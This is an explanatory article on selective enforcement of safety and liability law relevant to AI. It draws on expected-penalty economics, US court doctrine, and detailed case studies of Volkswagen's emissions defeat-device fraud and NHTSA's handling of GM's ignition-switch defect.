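# Selective enforcement of AI liability and safety law

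## How enforcement discretion works and when it becomes selective

Selective enforcement means treating similar breaches of a law differently for reasons unrelated to their seriousness or the strength of the evidence. It matters for AI because most law on AI harm relies on public bodies to enforce it. Some of that law is new, such as statutes that require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report accidents. Much of it is older, such as rules on consumer protection, personal data, discrimination and defective products, which also apply to chatbots and self-driving cars. A company that breaks these rules is usually not penalized until somebody notices, decides to act and carries the case through.

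Enforcement discretion is an enforcer's freedom to decide whether, when and against whom to act. The enforcer may be a regulator, a prosecutor or an attorney general (the chief legal officer of a US state, usually an elected politician). Officials need some discretion, and they often use it for mundane reasons such as a shortage of lawyers. But the freedom that lets an official drop a trivial case also lets them drop a case against a friend, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two decisions apart. AI-specific law is so new that most of the evidence on how officials use this discretion comes from other fields, such as car safety, banking and pollution.

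### From breach to payment

A company pays a penalty for a breach only if the breach passes through five stages: detection, the opening of a case, pursuit, the setting of a penalty and collection. Different people decide at each stage.

Enforcers often rely on others to detect breaches. Inspectors find some, but employees, customers, journalists and competitors report others, and the company itself may know long before any of them. The economist George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, noted that society leaves people to detect minor offences against themselves, such as shoplifting and simple trespass. Relying on victims works badly for some AI rules. If a developer promises a safety test and never runs it, there may be no victim to complain, and perhaps only a few employees know.

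Once a report arrives, an official, usually a case handler or the head of a unit, decides whether to open a case. That official works under priorities set by an elected or politically appointed chief. If the official closes the file at this stage, the public may never hear of it.

Investigators and lawyers then choose which documents to demand, whether to settle, and whether to go to court. Some cases also need a second office's approval. Under the drug statute at issue in the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the health secretary can recommend a criminal prosecution, but only the Attorney General can bring it. Federal prosecutors also control plea deals, grants of immunity and sentencing recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025).

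A judge, jury or regulator sets the penalty within the statute's limits, unless the two sides settle, in which case they largely negotiate it themselves. Appeals can delay payment for years, and the company can go bankrupt in the meantime, so the government may collect much less than the announced fine.

### The expected penalty

The standard way to put these stages together comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against what they stand to lose. In its simplest form the calculation is:

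expected penalty = probability of paying × size of penalty

Stigler gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain loss of $100. Becker defined the probability of conviction as convictions divided by all offences, including undiscovered ones. For a company facing the five stages, this probability is the product of the chances that a case passes each stage, given that it passed the one before.

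In this invented example, the fine for a breach is $1 million. The table compares 1,000 breaches by an ordinary firm with 1,000 by a firm that has friends in the enforcer's office, and it combines pursuit and penalty into a single step.

| Stage | Chance, ordinary firm | Breaches left | Chance, favoured firm | Breaches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.3 | 300 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Case opened | 0.2 | 60 | 0.05 | 15 |
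| Case pursued to a penalty | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Penalty collected | 0.8 | 24 | 0.8 | 6 |

The ordinary firm pays a fine for 24 breaches in 1,000, so its expected penalty is 0.024 × $1 million, or $24,000 per breach. The favoured firm's expected penalty is $6,000, although the law, the fine and the evidence are the same for both. If skipping a safety check saves $20,000 and both firms care only about money, the ordinary firm will run the check and the favoured firm will skip it.

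The chances at each stage of enforcement multiply, so cutting any one of them to a quarter cuts the expected penalty to a quarter. A favour is therefore equally effective at any stage, and a sensible official would grant it at the stage the fewest people are watching.

To raise the expected penalty to $1 million, the fine would have to be about $42 million for the ordinary firm and about $167 million for the favoured firm. Stigler's objection to raising fines this way is that penalties also have to rise with the size of the offence, since a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal $5,000. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than a change in the punishment does, though he could find no prominent theory that explained this. If they are right, the favoured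 firm's lower chance of facing a case weakens deterrence more than a comparison of expected penalties would show.

The formula is a first approximation, as Stigler called it, and leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the fears of individual managers. Becker's fuller version allows for attitudes to risk by replacing dollars with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. If an offender gains *Y* and faces a fine *f* with probability *p*, the offender's expected utility is *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*). A company that dreads a ruinous fine will behave better than the average loss would predict.

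### Why enforcers do not pursue everything

Complete enforcement would cost far too much. Stigler observed that a state with enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but no society wants to pay for that, and an agency that chased every suspect would also punish more innocent people. He used the US Federal Trade Commission as an example of ordinary regulatory work. In fiscal 1966, it inspected 12,625 plants for honest labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases. Stigler complained that the commission had no criterion for whether this was the right amount of enforcement.

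Many breaches are also trivial. The drug statute at issue in *Heckler* expressly lets the health secretary respond to a minor violation with a written notice, and few people would object to that.

Some laws are too broad for anyone to enforce in full. Murray's 2025 law review article, *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement*, recounts a survey from around 1930 of some 300 American district attorneys, the local chief prosecutors. Almost all said their statute books held many laws they never enforced, including Sunday closing laws, bans on adultery and parts of the traffic code. A rule that no chatbot may ever mislead a consumer would also be too broad to enforce in full, since any large provider would probably break it every day.

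This is a strong case for discretion, but it does not justify every decision not to enforce. The laws that the district attorneys neglected included civil rights laws, and Murray adds that prosecutors have at various times let lynching and crimes by police go unprosecuted. Murray also notes that reform-minded prosecutors tend to publish their policies of non-enforcement, while conventional ones have often granted the same kind of leniency informally and in secret. Outsiders can check individual decisions against a published policy. Scarce staff and petty breaches justify setting priorities, and an enforcer can usually announce those priorities, but it would not announce a favour.

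### Three failures and the evidence for each

Under-enforcement means pursuing few breaches of any kind, whoever commits them. Selective leniency means sparing a favoured offender while penalising others for the same conduct. Selective punishment means pursuing a disfavoured offender for conduct the enforcer tolerates in everyone else.

Showing under-enforcement requires comparing the number of cases with a count of breaches that is independent of the enforcer's case files, such as one from random inspections. If the ratio of cases to breaches is low for everybody, the cause is probably a lack of money or will, or a badly drafted law. Showing selective leniency or selective punishment requires a comparator, a similar offender whom the enforcer treated differently.

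Suppose a regulator closes its file on a company whose founder gave money to the governor. The regulator may have done the founder a favour, or the evidence may have been weak. One way to tell is to compare how the regulator handled equally weak evidence against companies whose founders gave nothing. The cases must also match closely on harm, past breaches and cooperation. Even a close match shows only that the treatment differed, so one also needs evidence of motive, such as a chief who overruled the staff without giving a reason. Researchers who measure political influence reduce some of these problems by comparing large numbers of firms, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so some breaches may have no good comparator.

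Under-enforcement makes selective punishment easy, though it is not itself selective punishment. In the invented example, the enforcer knows of 300 breaches by the ordinary firm and leaves 240 alone. An official with a grudge can pick one of those 240 and bring a sound case. The defendant will then struggle to prove anything improper, because the legal test requires discrimination that is intentional and "not simply a product of lax enforcement" (Reed Smith, *The vindictive prosecution defense back with a vengeance*, a law firm's commentary).

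Undetected breaches bias every count of this kind. In the table, the ordinary firm faces 60 cases and the favoured firm 15, but a firm that received no favours would also face 15 if it hid its breaches well enough to cut the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.075. An outsider who sees only the cases cannot tell the favoured firm from the one that hides its breaches. Counts can also conceal favouritism, since an enforcer can favour a company by never inspecting it, which leaves the company with an apparently clean record. Calculating Becker's probability requires dividing by the total number of offences, which nobody knows.

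### What US courts will review

Courts in many places accept enforcement discretion. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, accepts it for data protection regulators. In the United States, three Supreme Court rulings settle much of how courts respond to a federal enforcer's choices.

*Heckler v. Chaney* concerns decisions not to act. Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for warnings on labels, seizures and prosecutions because the states planned to execute them with drugs that the FDA had approved only for medical use. The FDA refused, an appeals court sided with the prisoners, and the Supreme Court reversed.

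Justice Rehnquist's opinion created a presumption that courts may not review an agency's refusal to enforce. An agency has to decide whether a breach occurred, whether it would win and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and Rehnquist thought agencies were far better placed than judges to make those decisions. He added that an agency that declines to act is not using coercive power against anyone, whereas one that acts gives a court something definite to review.

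*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) presumes that courts cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, but the presumption gives way where Congress has set guidelines for using the enforcement power. Justice Rehnquist's opinion cited *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), which involved a statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about an election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation. The *Chaney* Court left open what would happen if an agency adopted a policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". Justice Brennan, concurring, thought courts could still review a refusal to enforce that was obtained through a bribe.

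Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption against review was contrary to the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce, deferring to the agency unless something suggested abuse. The difference matters a great deal for selective leniency. Marshall's approach would let a plaintiff with evidence of favouritism take it to a judge, whereas the majority's requires the plaintiff first to find a statute that sets standards for the agency or to fit within one of the exceptions.

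In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the defendants claimed that prosecutors had singled them out by race. The Court held, by eight votes to one according to the Federalist Society's case summary, that they had to show that the government had failed to prosecute similar suspects of other races. A later federal ruling from Delaware, available on FindLaw, sets out a two-part test. The defendant needs clear evidence both that similar people escaped prosecution for the same offence and that the prosecutor chose the defendant on an unjustifiable ground such as race, religion or some arbitrary factor.

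Finding a comparator is the hardest part of the test. The law review article *Race and Selective Prosecution* points out that the *Armstrong* defendants could in theory have searched state court records for white people whom state prosecutors had charged, but that no such records exist for people who were never prosecuted at all. Politicians have also lost these claims. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington applied the "particularly demanding" standard and rejected Donald Trump's claim (Just Security, *Order and opinion denying Trump motion to dismiss the indictment*, 2024). A congresswoman from New Jersey lost a motion alleging selective enforcement after a hearing in October 2025 (FindLaw's copy of the decision). Defendants often also claim vindictive prosecution, meaning retaliation for using a legal right, which Lawfare describes as hard to prove too.

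The Congressional Research Service notes that only defendants can claim selective prosecution. *Armstrong* therefore does not help people injured by a favoured company.

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Texas* (2023) prevents most federal lawsuits that accuse an enforcer of doing too little. Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that told immigration officers to concentrate on suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent unlawful entrants. The states argued that two statutes required more arrests, and a trial court found that the shortfall cost them money. Eight justices nonetheless agreed that the states lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, reasoned that nobody has a legally recognised interest in the prosecution of someone else. He applied this principle even though the statutes said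 officers "shall" make the arrests. He noted that all five administrations of the previous 27 years had found that they lacked the resources to arrest everyone the statutes covered.

The Supreme Court said its answer might change if the executive wholly abandoned its duties, or if Congress authorised particular victims of under-enforcement to sue and courts to order more enforcement. The majority did not say whether such a statute would be constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits States’ Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies* (2023) suggests that the ruling may reach well beyond immigration. The ruling does not bind state courts, which follow their own rules on who may sue, and this matters because state attorneys general enforce many AI laws. For those who cannot sue, Kavanaugh pointed to congressional oversight, budgets and elections. These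 are reasonable checks on an enforcer with bad priorities, but rather weak when politicians are accused of protecting a friend.

### Two ways around an unwilling enforcer

A private right of action in a statute lets people harmed by a breach sue without waiting for an enforcer. Cheryl Dowd explains in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, her note on the ruling of that name, that an agency's decision not to act does not block such a suit.

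A mandatory enforcement trigger is a rule that requires an enforcer to take a specified step once a specified event occurs. The union election statute in *Dunlop* contains two such triggers. The Secretary of Labor must investigate when a member complains, and must sue after finding probable cause.

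## Volkswagen's emissions fraud in the United States and Germany

Volkswagen, Germany's largest carmaker, spent years selling diesel cars with software that made them look clean in official emissions tests. It did much the same thing in the United States and in Europe, so the case shows how two sets of enforcers treated similar conduct by one company. American authorities obtained about $20 billion over some 590,000 cars. German prosecutors fined the Volkswagen group a little over €2.3 billion, although about ten million affected cars were outside the United States and Canada. More ordinary factors explain a good part of this gap, though the suspicion that Germany went easy on a national champion has some merit.

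### How the defeat device worked

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. Carmakers can remove most of the NOx with exhaust equipment, but some of that equipment burns extra fuel and some uses a urea solution that drivers have to refill. A carmaker gains by turning the equipment down when nobody is measuring emissions. A defeat device is a feature that does this in ordinary driving. American and European law both ban defeat devices, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

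The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, is the fullest official account of the fraud. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits. They concluded that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, and decided to cheat using software that detected emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software recognised that pattern, it ran the emission controls properly. On the road it switched to a second mode, in which the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides (NOx).

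Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In 2014 they rewrote the software so that a car would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, since a car tested on rollers isn't steered. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

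### From a road test to a notice of violation

Engineers at West Virginia University, rather than a government agency, found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five Californian routes, covering motorways, city streets and hilly country roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

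| Car | NOx equipment | NOx on the five routes, against the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times | Below the limit |
| B | Urea system | 5 to 20 times | Below the limit |
| C | Urea system | At or below, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

The engineers did not name the makes and limited their conclusions to these three cars. Cars A and B were a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and car C was a BMW. The BMW met the limit on most of the same routes, which made it harder to blame the Volkswagens' results on the roads or the equipment.

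The California Air Resources Board then questioned Volkswagen, in coordination with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and ran more tests. The U.S. Department of Justice said Volkswagen employees spent over 18 months supplying data meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults. The regulators had strong leverage because carmakers cannot sell a new model year in the United States without a certificate. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted using the software only after it became clear that the agencies would not certify its 2016 diesels.

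The EPA issued that notice on 18 September 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced that California had sent a separate compliance letter and that both agencies had opened investigations. A second notice in November covered larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars with defeat devices went back to model year 2009, and the agency did not announce routine screening for such devices until a week after the first notice. American officials had therefore missed the fraud for about six years, and they did much better than European officials only after someone gave them the evidence.

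### What Volkswagen paid in the United States

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. It agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and three years under an independent monitor. It paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over pollution, customs fraud and financial violations. Two settlements in 2016, of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, had already dealt with the cars and the environmental damage. Most of the larger settlement was for buying back cars and compensating their owners.

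The penalties alone come to about $7,300 per car, and the whole package to about $34,000. Because the second figure includes refunds, it is a better measure of what the fraud cost the company once it was caught than of its punishment.

A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees, but the Justice Department believed that five were living in Germany, which does not extradite its own citizens to the United States. The sixth, Oliver Schmidt, was arrested while visiting Miami and sentenced to seven years in prison.

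### What European officials knew and did

European officials had good reason to investigate much earlier. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry after the scandal. The committee's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) found that the European Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's own research body, the Joint Research Centre, confirmed this in a series of studies from 2010–2011.

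In April 2012 the centre emailed Commission officials about a diesel car that met its emissions limit only between 20 and 30 °C, roughly the temperature of the official test. One official replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Nobody followed it up, and the director-general of that official's department later told the inquiry that the email never reached him. The centre raised the possibility of defeat strategies again in a 2013 report. The EU had already banned defeat devices because American regulators had caught carmakers using them in the 1990s.

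Some of the evidence was public by October 2014, when the ICCT (2014) published road tests of 15 diesel cars, combining the West Virginia results with European data. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data sat on the Commission's working group on road testing. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that most experts and officials blamed the gap between laboratory and road emissions on an unrealistic laboratory test, which carmakers could legally tune their cars to pass. This explanation was reasonable at first and partly true for many cars, but it was also convenient because nobody had to accuse a carmaker of wrongdoing.

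The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's federal motor transport authority, was best placed to check. The KBA grants type approval, which certifies that a model meets the rules and allows the maker to sell it throughout the EU. Neither the KBA nor any other European authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015. For type approval they relied on one predictable laboratory test, often carried out in the carmaker's own laboratory and supervised by an inspection firm that the carmaker had chosen. An inspection firm that ran extra tests on its own initiative would have had to pay for them and risked losing the client.

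The KBA moved quickly after the American notice. It began examining Volkswagen's engines three days later, on 21 September 2015, and had examined 59 diesel vehicles by 9 December, according to an official paper in the files of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In October the KBA refused to let Volkswagen remove the software voluntarily and ordered the recall of 2.4 million cars in Germany, as DW's *VW recalls ordered* (2015) reported. The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told parliament in November that Germany was well ahead of the Americans, who had no recall timetable yet (Bundesregierung (2015)).

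Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) ordered a mandatory recall, although Gieseke and Gerbrandy concluded that no national authority had done so. The order was less confrontational than it sounds. In *Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) Decides on Recall*, Volkswagen welcomed the decision and said it put into effect a plan the company had submitted the week before.

The inquiry's harsher finding, that the failure to monitor and enforce the ban on defeat devices breached EU law, is better supported. EU law had required every member state to have effective penalties for the devices since 2009, but by early 2017 no state had imposed one on a carmaker under those rules, and no authority had withdrawn a type approval. The committee also accused the Commission of maladministration. According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends itself after provisional report from European Parliament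 committee of inquiry*, Commission spokeswoman Lucia Caudet responded to the draft findings by pointing out that European law clearly banned the devices. This was true but did not address the committee's complaint about enforcement.

Prosecutors, rather than the KBA, imposed the German fines. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, fined the company €1 billion for failing to supervise its staff. The fine covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 per car. Only €5 million of it was a penalty, and the other €995 million took away the company's profit from the breach. Later that year Munich prosecutors fined Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, €800 million, and in 2019 Stuttgart prosecutors fined Porsche, another subsidiary, €535 million.

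### Why the outcomes differed

The state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of Volkswagen's voting rights and two seats on its supervisory board, and the state's justice minister is the superior of the Braunschweig prosecutors who handled the case. This is the strongest reason to suspect leniency. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German prosecutors could not issue European arrest warrants, because ministers could instruct them in individual cases. But no instruction to spare Volkswagen has become public, and the Braunschweig prosecutors charged its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, with fraud.

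The Audi and Porsche fines are a better test of whether Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen affected enforcement. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg own no stake in the company, yet their prosecutors also set fines by adding a small penalty to the profits, and their totals were smaller. The KBA answers to the federal government, which is not a shareholder either. Lower Saxony's stake may have had undocumented effects, but German enforcement looks much the same where the responsible government owns no shares.

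The influence of the car industry as a whole explains more. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that industry experts held over half the seats in the EU working group on road tests and repeatedly reopened settled questions. They attributed the delays in introducing these tests partly to lobbying and to a wish to spare carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis. Eleven member states, including Italy and the United Kingdom, strongly opposed the Commission's stricter proposal on how far cars could exceed the NOx limit on the road. As a result, new models could legally emit 2.1 times the limit from 2017. Under-enforcement before 2015 benefited Volkswagen's competitors as well as Volkswagen.

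There are hints that later enforcement was more selective. The KBA accused Fiat Chrysler of using a banned device in cars that Italy had approved, and the Italian authorities disagreed. Apart from the Volkswagen engines already exposed, no authority concluded that a car it had approved contained such a device. National favouritism could explain this pattern, but so could reluctance to admit a mistake. However, the KBA later issued recall notices for larger Audi diesels, according to Volkswagen's *Affected vehicles in the EU/rest of world*.

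Weaker German and European law explains much of the difference in how much Volkswagen paid in the two countries. German law does not allow criminal convictions of companies, and it caps the penalty part of a corporate fine at €10 million for intentional breaches and €5 million for negligent ones. European carmakers did not have to disclose how their software controlled emissions until 2016, whereas the EPA's demand that Volkswagen explain its software led to the confession. The breach was also smaller under European law, because the limit for most of these cars was 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, about four times the American one. The KBA could therefore accept a software update as a fix. German officials told the inquiry that this was also why they planned no fines under the type-approval rules.

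That last step was a choice. EU law required states to penalise the use of defeat devices, and recalling the cars did not undo the offence. German officials could also have withdrawn type approvals. Dobrindt said that Volkswagen had agreed to recall its cars because withdrawal was imminent, so the threat evidently worked.

Technical weakness is the least convincing explanation for European authorities' failure to detect the fraud. Some small authorities did lack staff and laboratories, and checking the software line by line would have been impractical. But the Joint Research Centre had judged portable emissions-testing equipment reliable enough in November 2010, and the law allowed authorities to run extra tests. A university team exposed the problem by testing three cars. The KBA, Germany's vehicle authority, completed 59 examinations in under three months, which suggests that it had earlier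 lacked the will to look more than the means.

Conversely, American officials may have punished Volkswagen because it was foreign, and a comparison with an earlier settlement makes them look biased. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines, most of them American, settled similar allegations covering about 1.3 million engines for civil penalties of $83.4 million, or roughly $64 per engine. Volkswagen paid about $2,500 per car in civil penalties for pollution and customs violations.

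Cummins, an American engine maker, is a better comparator because its case is more recent. In December 2023 it agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion over about 960,000 pickup engines, some 630,000 of which allegedly had defeat devices. That is between $1,700 and $2,700 per engine, depending on which engines are counted, and is close to Volkswagen's figure. Unlike Volkswagen, Cummins faced no criminal charges, but Volkswagen had also destroyed documents and misled investigators for over a year. The Cummins penalty makes it hard to attribute Volkswagen's treatment mainly to its nationality, though two comparators cannot settle the matter. Statistical studies of American pollution enforcement give a broader view of political influence.

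### Repairs to European enforcement

In January 2016 the Commission proposed new type-approval rules, which became Regulation 2018/858 and took effect in September 2020. National authorities must now test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations a year, and a fifth of those tests must cover emissions. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car, provided no member state has already penalised the same breach. At that rate, the Commission could have fined Volkswagen up to €72 billion for the 2.4 million cars recalled in Germany.

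The regulation requires national authorities to look for violations but lets the Commission decide whether to impose fines. It removes the worst feature of the old system, that only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. The Commission also depends less on any one carmaker than a national ministry does, though the record on the 2012 email is not encouraging.

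In November 2022, the Court of Justice also gave environmental groups a way to challenge the KBA's approvals in court (case C-873/19). The KBA had approved a software update for Volkswagen cars that still reduced emission controls outside a certain temperature range, known as a thermal window. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, challenged the approval, but German law gave it no right to sue because the approval did not infringe its individual rights. The Court held that EU law and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, required Germany to let such groups sue.

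The judges also ruled that a thermal window is lawful only if it is strictly necessary to prevent immediate risks to the engine that would create a specific danger while driving. Even then, it is unlawful if it would operate for most of the year. In February 2023 a court in Schleswig found for Deutsche Umwelthilfe, and the KBA and Volkswagen appealed. The ruling lets environmental groups in Europe have a judge examine an enforcer's leniency, which the US Supreme Court largely prevents outsiders from doing. It allows them to challenge an approval but not to demand a fine.

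German buyers had to rely on their own lawsuits. Germany had no collective action for consumers until November 2018, when a new law let consumer associations sue on behalf of people who registered. A national federation of these associations sued Volkswagen under this law, and the company settled in 2020 for up to €830 million, paying individual owners between €1,350 and €6,257. In May 2020 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that Volkswagen had deliberately harmed its customers in a way that offended common decency. Buyers could return their cars for the purchase price, minus a deduction for the distance driven.

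These suits achieved more for German owners than the KBA did, but the results came five years after the scandal, and the owners received less than American owners did. Such claims can also fail. In July 2026, several other carmakers largely won the first stage of mass litigation over their diesels in the United Kingdom, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

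### Managers on trial and a change in American policy

German criminal courts have moved slowly. Winterkorn's trial began in September 2024 and broke off within weeks because of his health. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, in a judgment open to appeal. A fifth trial, with six defendants, opened there on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke (Rhein-Zeitung, *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, 2026). The news agency dpa-AFX described it as the last. In *VW-Dieselskandal*, a survey of the trials published earlier that month, Brahmann (2026) wrote that they still had not settled who was responsible.

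Volkswagen's own claims against its managers have had little more success. The company settled with Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, in 2021, with its shareholders' approval. Stadler was to pay €4.1 million towards damage estimated at about €300 million, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026). In October 2026 an appeal court in Celle declared the settlement ineffective (ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026)). A manager who expects to pay about 1% of the damage, years later, has little financial reason to stop a fraud.

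The United States has since relaxed part of its enforcement. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system, the computer that monitors its emission controls. Mechanics who remove pollution equipment from diesel trucks commonly reprogram this system so the truck still runs. The department cited its enforcement discretion and kept civil penalties available. The policy does not cover lying to regulators or destroying documents, so a carmaker that behaved as Volkswagen did could still face criminal charges.

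## Car safety: General Motors' ignition switches and Tesla's driver assistance

Carmakers in the United States certify the safety of their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once the cars are on the road. It therefore cannot refuse to certify a new model, as emissions regulators did with Volkswagen's diesels. Its staff decide every day which complaints to follow up, and outsiders see few of those decisions. Mostly because they were overworked and poorly trained, they passed over a defect in General Motors (GM) cars that was later tied to 124 deaths. The evidence that NHTSA went easy on Tesla is weaker than the circumstances suggest. That case looks worse than GM's because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had a prominent role in the government that cut NHTSA's staff.

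### How NHTSA chooses its cases

Carmakers certify that their own models meet federal standards, which cover brakes, mirrors, airbags and much else. NHTSA then buys some cars from dealers and tests them, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how much this system leaves to the carmaker. Tesla told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard and put it into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, partly to find out how many standards Tesla had treated as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

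Because a car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, the law also requires makers to tell NHTSA about safety defects within five days and to repair them free of charge. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for unreported defects, relying on owners' complaints and makers' quarterly reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Staff screen this material and propose investigations, which managers accept or reject. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation.

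A formal investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA aims to finish within eight months. If the problem looks serious, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, with a target of 18 months, and may then ask for a recall. It can order one if the carmaker refuses, but carmakers nearly always agree to a recall before that happens.

Very few complaints lead to a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed a closer look, and opened 88 investigations, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). It also oversaw 966 recalls that year. The agency explained the small number of investigations by saying that manufacturers often agree to a recall after informal discussions. That is probably true, and it saves time, but it also means that much of the agency's bargaining with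 carmakers happens before there is a public file.

### What NHTSA knew about the GM switch

The ignition switch in several small GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch did not meet the company's own specification, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. GM later rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. By the spring of 2012 its staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company waited about 20 months before telling NHTSA.

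GM's silence only partly excuses NHTSA, which had received evidence of the defect for a decade. The fullest account is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits NHTSA. It counted 9,266 complaints about the affected models between 2003 and the recall in February 2014. Many concerned other faults, but some described the switch defect exactly. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed this complaint under headlight switches.

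The best evidence came from a Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt. In February 2007 the trooper wrote that the ignition had apparently slipped into the "accessory" position and stopped the airbags from deploying. The trooper had also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while moving. GM sent the trooper's report to the agency in June 2007. Two employees reviewed it, and neither noted the link between the switch and the airbags. NHTSA's crash investigators had raised the same possibility in a report that April, but the defects office said its staff never reviewed that report.

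### The decisions of 2007 and 2010

In September 2007 a screener proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to deploy in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel of managers and staff rejected the proposal in November and recorded no reason. Staff later told DOT OIG that the panel thought the airbags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and had left the road. An airbag investigator also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.

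NHTSA's head of enforcement, who was not at the meeting, had told the managers that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on". The managers agreed only to monitor the problem. The screener who was supposed to do this left in 2008, and nobody took over.

In 2010 another screener suggested reopening the proposal because of new complaints. The airbag investigator updated the earlier analysis and found that the complaint rate was falling, so the screener dropped the idea. Complaint rates were a poor guide because drivers killed in crashes cannot file complaints. In 2011 the defects office compared 22 vehicles using a wider set of reports. The Cobalt ranked second for injuries involving airbags and fourth for deaths, but the office still did not open an investigation.

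A lawsuit did more to expose the defect. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued GM. Their engineer took apart switches from different years and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. GM recalled the cars less than a year after the family's lawyer questioned the switch's designer under oath about the change.

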